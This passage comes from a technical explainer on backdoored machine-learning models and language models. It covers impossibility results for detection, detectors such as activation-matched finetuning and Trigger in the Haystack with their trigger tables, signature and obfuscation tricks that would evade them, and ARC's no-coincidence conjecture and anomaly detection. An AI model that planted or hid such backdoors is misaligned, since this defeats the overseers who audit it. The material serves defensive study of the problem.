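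The equivalence fails for models that generate text or other open-ended output, because two good answers to the same prompt can differ. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which each input has a difficulty level k, and a valid answer is another input at least about √k levels higher. Training on K examples lets a model answer inputs up to a level proportional to K. An attacker can feed the model's answers back to it until they reach a level it can't handle. A defender with on the order of √K fresh examples, or about 1,000 for a model trained on a million, can answer these harder inputs. But part of the data is encrypted, and under several cryptographic assumptions no efficient defender can tell which inputs are too hard for the model, even with polynomially many more examples than the model had. This shows that a defender can sometimes answer the inputs a model fails on without being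 able to flag them. The task is artificial, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in real language models.

### Certifying the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoors require the supplier to choose the random numbers used in training. The researchers suggest three ways to prevent this. The customer can provide the numbers, the supplier can prove that it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly using a coin-flipping protocol.

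In a simple protocol of this kind, each server picks a random string and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, which hides the string but prevents the server from changing it later. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings and add them bit by bit, modulo 2. For example, 0110 and 1011 give 1101. If even one server chose its string at random, the result is random too. A dishonest server that disliked the outcome could refuse to reveal its string and force a new attempt. But a few extra attempts would not help it plant Gaussian pancakes, because honestly generated weights almost never match them by chance.

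The supplier must also prove that it used these numbers and ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Together, these checks would rule out the planted Fourier-feature and sparse-direction backdoors. They would also block the near-collision backdoor, because the supplier could no longer choose the key before the weights.

Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. A more serious limitation is that the customer has to specify the whole procedure, which suits a customer who lacks only computing power. A customer who also relies on the supplier's expertise lets the supplier choose the architecture, the data or the training method, and a proof of correct execution does not show that those choices were honest. If the specification included poisoned examples, the supplier could follow it perfectly and still deliver a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues leave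 this case open.

### What detectors find in language models

Detectors often succeed against backdoors that researchers planted in language models by ordinary training. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, test a method that assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. They train a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then look for new prompts on which the two models' activations differ most.

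They ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. The ranking score below is 1 if the groups most closely related to the backdoor come first. The last two columns show how much the activations differed on actual triggers and on near misses, in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

| Trigger | Ranking score | Score of a random ranking | Actual triggers | Near misses |
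|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Claim of federal employment plus a policy question | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Literal deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 | 33 |
| Memorised suffix that unlocks harmful answers | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95 | 5.9 |

The ranking score is the fairer test, because an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot measure the last two columns. The score is well above chance in every row, but the researchers included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The results therefore depend on how well an auditor's own prompts cover the hidden behaviour.

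Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. This training did not hide the backdoor without weakening it. They tested only this kind of evasion, so the result doesn't rule out better ones.

Language models memorise some of the poisoned examples from their training, and Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner from Microsoft, extracts these to reconstruct the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, even a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoored model of their own, they found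 only weak signs of memorisation.

The impossibility theorems show only that particular constructions defeat every efficient test, so these successes do not contradict them. These experiments planted behaviours by training on examples, which can only install trigger rules that an efficient algorithm can learn. Such rules also tend to respond to inputs other than the intended trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also produced harmful responses in the backdoored models it tested. An auditor who tries inputs close to the trigger may therefore see something unusual.

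A digital signature has no such neighbourhood, because changing one bit of a valid signature normally makes it invalid, and an invalid signature leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. An attacker who adds the signature check by hand also leaves no poisoned examples for a scanner to extract. Comparing activations might still reveal that the network does some unexplained computation on every input, unless the supplier has obfuscated it. None of the backdoors in the table used a signature check or obfuscation, so the experiments do not show how these detectors would perform against backdoors that do.

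## Whether unusual behaviour always has a short explanation

No efficient algorithm can find the keys in the earlier constructions, but the keys exist, and anyone with one can quickly show what is unusual about the weights. A more basic question is whether every sufficiently unusual circuit or network has a short explanation that someone could check, even if nobody can find it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published AlgoZoo, conjectures that something close to this is true.

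The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians believe, without proof, that every digit appears equally often in π. He proposed a "no-coincidence principle", which holds that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, there should be an argument that makes this unsurprising, even if it isn't a proof.

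### The conjecture for reversible circuits

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) turns this principle into a precise statement about reversible circuits. Every gate in these circuits can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs.

Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which takes a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

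1. For every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

The case n = 20 shows how unusual P is. The circuit has 60 bits, and about a trillion of its inputs end in 20 zeros. If it behaved like a random permutation, each of these inputs would have about a one in a million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such outputs. The probability of getting none is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), or about 10^(−455,000).

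Neyman suggests using random circuits with n² layers of n three-bit gates. At n = 20 there are only about 10^(56,000) of these, so none should have property P by chance. But some circuits do have it, such as the one that flips every bit, which turns the zeros at the end of the input into ones. Neyman's intuition is that every circuit with P has some structure that accounts for it, as this one does.

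The same comparison fails at n = 10, where there are about 10^(6,400) circuits and the probability is about 10^(−445). Many of these circuits should have P for no reason. V can check circuits this small by trying every input, so they are not a problem for the conjecture.

### What each condition requires

A single verifier has to work for circuits of every size. The first condition allows no exceptions, but the advice can be different for each circuit, and nobody has to be able to find it. The limit on the advice's length rules out listing the outputs for all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs. The second condition prevents V from accepting everything by requiring it to reject every possible advice string for nearly all random circuits.

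Since V can be wrong about the remaining 1 per cent, the advice does not have to be a proof. Neyman gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of those 2n bits end in n zeros, so about one of them should give an output that also ends in n zeros, and there is about a 37 per cent chance that none does. V has to accept the circuits with none, and knowing that the first n bits never change should be enough advice for it to do so. V would then also accept the other 63 per cent of such circuits, which is allowed because random circuits almost never have this form.

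If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which says that whenever the "yes" answers to a question have short certificates that are quick to check, the "no" answers do too. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so do the ARC researchers who replied to comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*. They argue that the conjecture's weaker requirement is much easier to meet, because V only has to detect structure that random circuits lack and that might lead to P.

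### Unfindable explanations and missing ones

For example, a circuit on three bits a, b and c might have three gates. The first flips c if a is 1, the second always flips c, and the third does the same as the first. The first and third gates cancel, so the circuit just flips c, and no input ending in 0 gives an output ending in 0. "Gates 1 and 3 cancel" is a complete explanation of this behaviour.

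Someone could use a similar method to disguise a circuit. Starting with the 60-bit circuit that flips every bit, they could insert thousands of cancelling gates and repeatedly replace small groups of gates with equivalent ones. The result might look random, but the list of changes would explain why it has P. A verifier could undo the changes one at a time, checking that each leaves the function the same, until only the flips remained. Without the list, finding any explanation might be infeasible.

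Now suppose that another circuit of the same size had P but no structure that could explain it. Running it on all trillion relevant inputs would confirm P, but there would be no shorter argument. One such circuit would not refute the conjecture, since V could have a list of exceptions built in. The conjecture would be false if every possible verifier failed on circuits like this at larger and larger sizes.

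Undetectable backdoors, like the disguised circuit, can have a short explanation that is hard to find. The key to a layer of Gaussian pancakes, for example, is a short, easily checked explanation of the pattern in the weights. The undetectability theorem rules out finding the key efficiently, but the conjecture is only that an explanation exists, so both can be true.

A verifier that satisfied the conjecture might still be of little use against backdoors, because the second condition concerns random circuits and attackers design theirs. Neyman describes a circuit whose input has three n-bit blocks, s, y and z. It leaves z unchanged if s passes some test, and otherwise flips every bit of z. The circuit has P exactly when no s passes the test. (Neyman's footnote has this the wrong way round, which must be a slip.)

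Suppose the test is whether G(s) = r, the same check on a generator's output used in the obfuscated backdoors. If the stored string r is random, the circuit almost certainly has P, so V must accept some explanation. A natural explanation is that G can produce at most one in 2ⁿ of the possible strings. But this also fits a circuit whose designer secretly chose r = G(s*), which makes the seed s* a trigger. V would accept this circuit too, unless there were also a short way to certify that no seed produces r.

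### Evidence for and against the conjecture

ARC believes the conjecture mainly because of the intuition behind Gowers's principle. Its researchers report in the comments that small random circuits with P have obvious structure, but they acknowledge that this might not hold for large ones. They also proved a similar statement about graphs with far more triangles than chance would produce, but considered that setting too simple to be informative.

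One commenter objected that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and that most facts about arbitrary programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. ARC replied that the advice need not be a proof, and that the conjecture concerns only a property too unlikely to occur by chance in any circuit. The conjecture does not imply, for example, that a particular program stops after exactly 100 steps for some special reason. This reply answers the objection about arbitrary facts, but it does not show that every circuit with P has P for a reason that someone could check.

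The lack of a known counterexample is weak evidence for the conjecture, because a counterexample would be very hard to establish. If someone described a family of circuits and proved that they all had P, that proof would serve as the advice. A refutation would therefore have to show that counterexamples exist without giving a provable example. De Bona (2025), in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, notes that refuting the conjecture would prove NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP, but still leans towards thinking that the conjecture is false.

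De Bona also shows that, under an extra assumption, a verifier that rejects 99 per cent of the circuits without P can be turned into one that rejects as close to 100 per cent of them as desired. The new verifier's running time may grow exponentially as the permitted error rate shrinks, so the result does not imply NP = coNP.

### A version for wide neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for a similar statement about neural networks. They first need a baseline of random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Without one, an apparently surprising property might be common. Neyman's first attempt used ordinary circuits instead of reversible ones, and it failed partly because many random ordinary circuits give the same output for every input.

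Dunbar and Aaronson study very wide networks with Gaussian weights, scaled so that the size of the signals stays constant from layer to layer. They prove that the correlation between the outputs for two different inputs shrinks exponentially with depth exactly when the activation function σ is nonlinear and has an average of zero over a standard bell curve. (The inputs must not be multiples of each other.)

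The reason is visible in a single step. If the signals for two inputs have correlation k at one layer, their correlation at the next layer is

c(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where z₁ and z₂ are standard normal numbers with correlation k. For k = 0, this is the square of σ's average divided by E[σ(z)²], so uncorrelated signals stay uncorrelated only if the average is zero.

Tanh, an S-shaped curve symmetric about zero, meets this condition, but ReLU does not because it is never negative. Two uncorrelated signals have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs, then 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68, and the correlation eventually approaches 1. It is therefore no coincidence when a deep random ReLU network responds to all inputs in nearly the same way. Subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, from every ReLU's output prevents this. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 over three layers.

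The proof relies on an approximation for wide networks and shows only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small. Earlier work had proved that the dependence is exponentially small for random reversible circuits.

Dunbar and Aaronson state the conjecture that a verifier like Neyman's exists for tanh networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs, but they take no position on whether it is true. The supposedly rare property is that no combination of inputs makes all n outputs negative.

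As stated, however, the property is not rare. Any given input makes all the outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and there are 2ⁿ inputs, so on average one input per network does this. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37 per cent of random networks have no such input, so V cannot accept all of these networks and also reject 99 per cent of random ones. This looks like an easily repaired oversight. If the property concerned only the first n/2 outputs, the expected number of such inputs would be 2^(n/2), and a network with none would again be extraordinarily unlikely.

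### Good behaviour for an unusual reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection, flagging inputs on which a model behaves well for an unusual reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The cameras normally show the diamond because it is there, but they could also show it because someone has tampered with them.

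The detector would start with an explanation of why the model predicts pictures of the diamond on trusted examples. For each new input, it would check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction, and flag the input if it doesn't. In the bank example, an explanation based on income and debt would not account for an approval that came from a hidden signature check.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies finding the explanation as the main technical risk and proposes learning it alongside the model. If each training step changes the model only slightly, a similarly small search might be enough to update the explanation.

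One difficulty is that an explanation can be longer than the rules it explains. The rules of the Game of Life, a simple cellular automaton, take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in its behaviour might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC answers that such a pattern matters only if it appears often, and that a search that uses no more compute than running the model should then find it.

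The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states this hope more formally. For every training procedure, there should be an explaining procedure that receives the same random seed and takes at most a constant factor longer than training. The explanation should then make it possible to estimate the model's average output at least as accurately as by running the model on random inputs for the same amount of time.

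Access to the seed makes a large difference. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) accepts that obfuscation could make finished weights impossible to analyse, and concludes that the explainer has to watch training as it happens. A developer who trains a model can do this, and would see any key chosen during training. A bank that gets its model from a dishonest supplier cannot, because the supplier controls the training and could falsify the training record.

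### When an explanation is not enough

Even a good explanation might not reveal which of two causes was at work on a particular input. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To check a number n, the test picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for any choice of a, and so does 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, because 2, 10 and 16 (each one less than a prime factor) all happen to divide 560. Someone who knew only Fermat's test could not tell whether a number had passed because it was prime or because of this kind of coincidence.

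Better tests can separate the two cases. For example, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67 when divided by 561, and 67² leaves remainder 1. If 561 were prime, only numbers with remainder 1 or −1 could have a square with remainder 1, so 561 is not prime. But there is no obvious way to derive this test automatically from Fermat's. Christiano, who wrote the post, knew of no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient method could distinguish, but gave only about a 20 per cent chance that such mechanisms can always be distinguished in a form strong enough to rule out tampered cameras.

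Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raises a different problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of a fact about the world, and nothing inside the model explains that fact. An explanation therefore has to take some regularities as given. But if it could also take as given that the model behaves well when asked, it would be useless for detecting deception.

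In a 2026 reply, an ARC researcher says the plan is now to assume only facts about the data, preferably the simplest ones, and to use them to explain everything the model computes. An explanation could assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", which is a simple fact, but it would have to derive the claim that a particular model always behaves well, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. This distinction is reasonable, but ARC has not yet tested it and expects to do so only once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

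The Alignment Research Center's clearest progress so far is on untrained networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method for estimating a random network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

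The method relies on the weights being random, so to work on a trained network it would need advice about the network's structure. ARC has considered using a short compression of the weights as the advice, but doubts that this will work as stated. If a network first computed a one-way function of its own weights, the useful advice might instead be a compression of that function's output.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is much less developed. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while working on explaining why models perform well at all.
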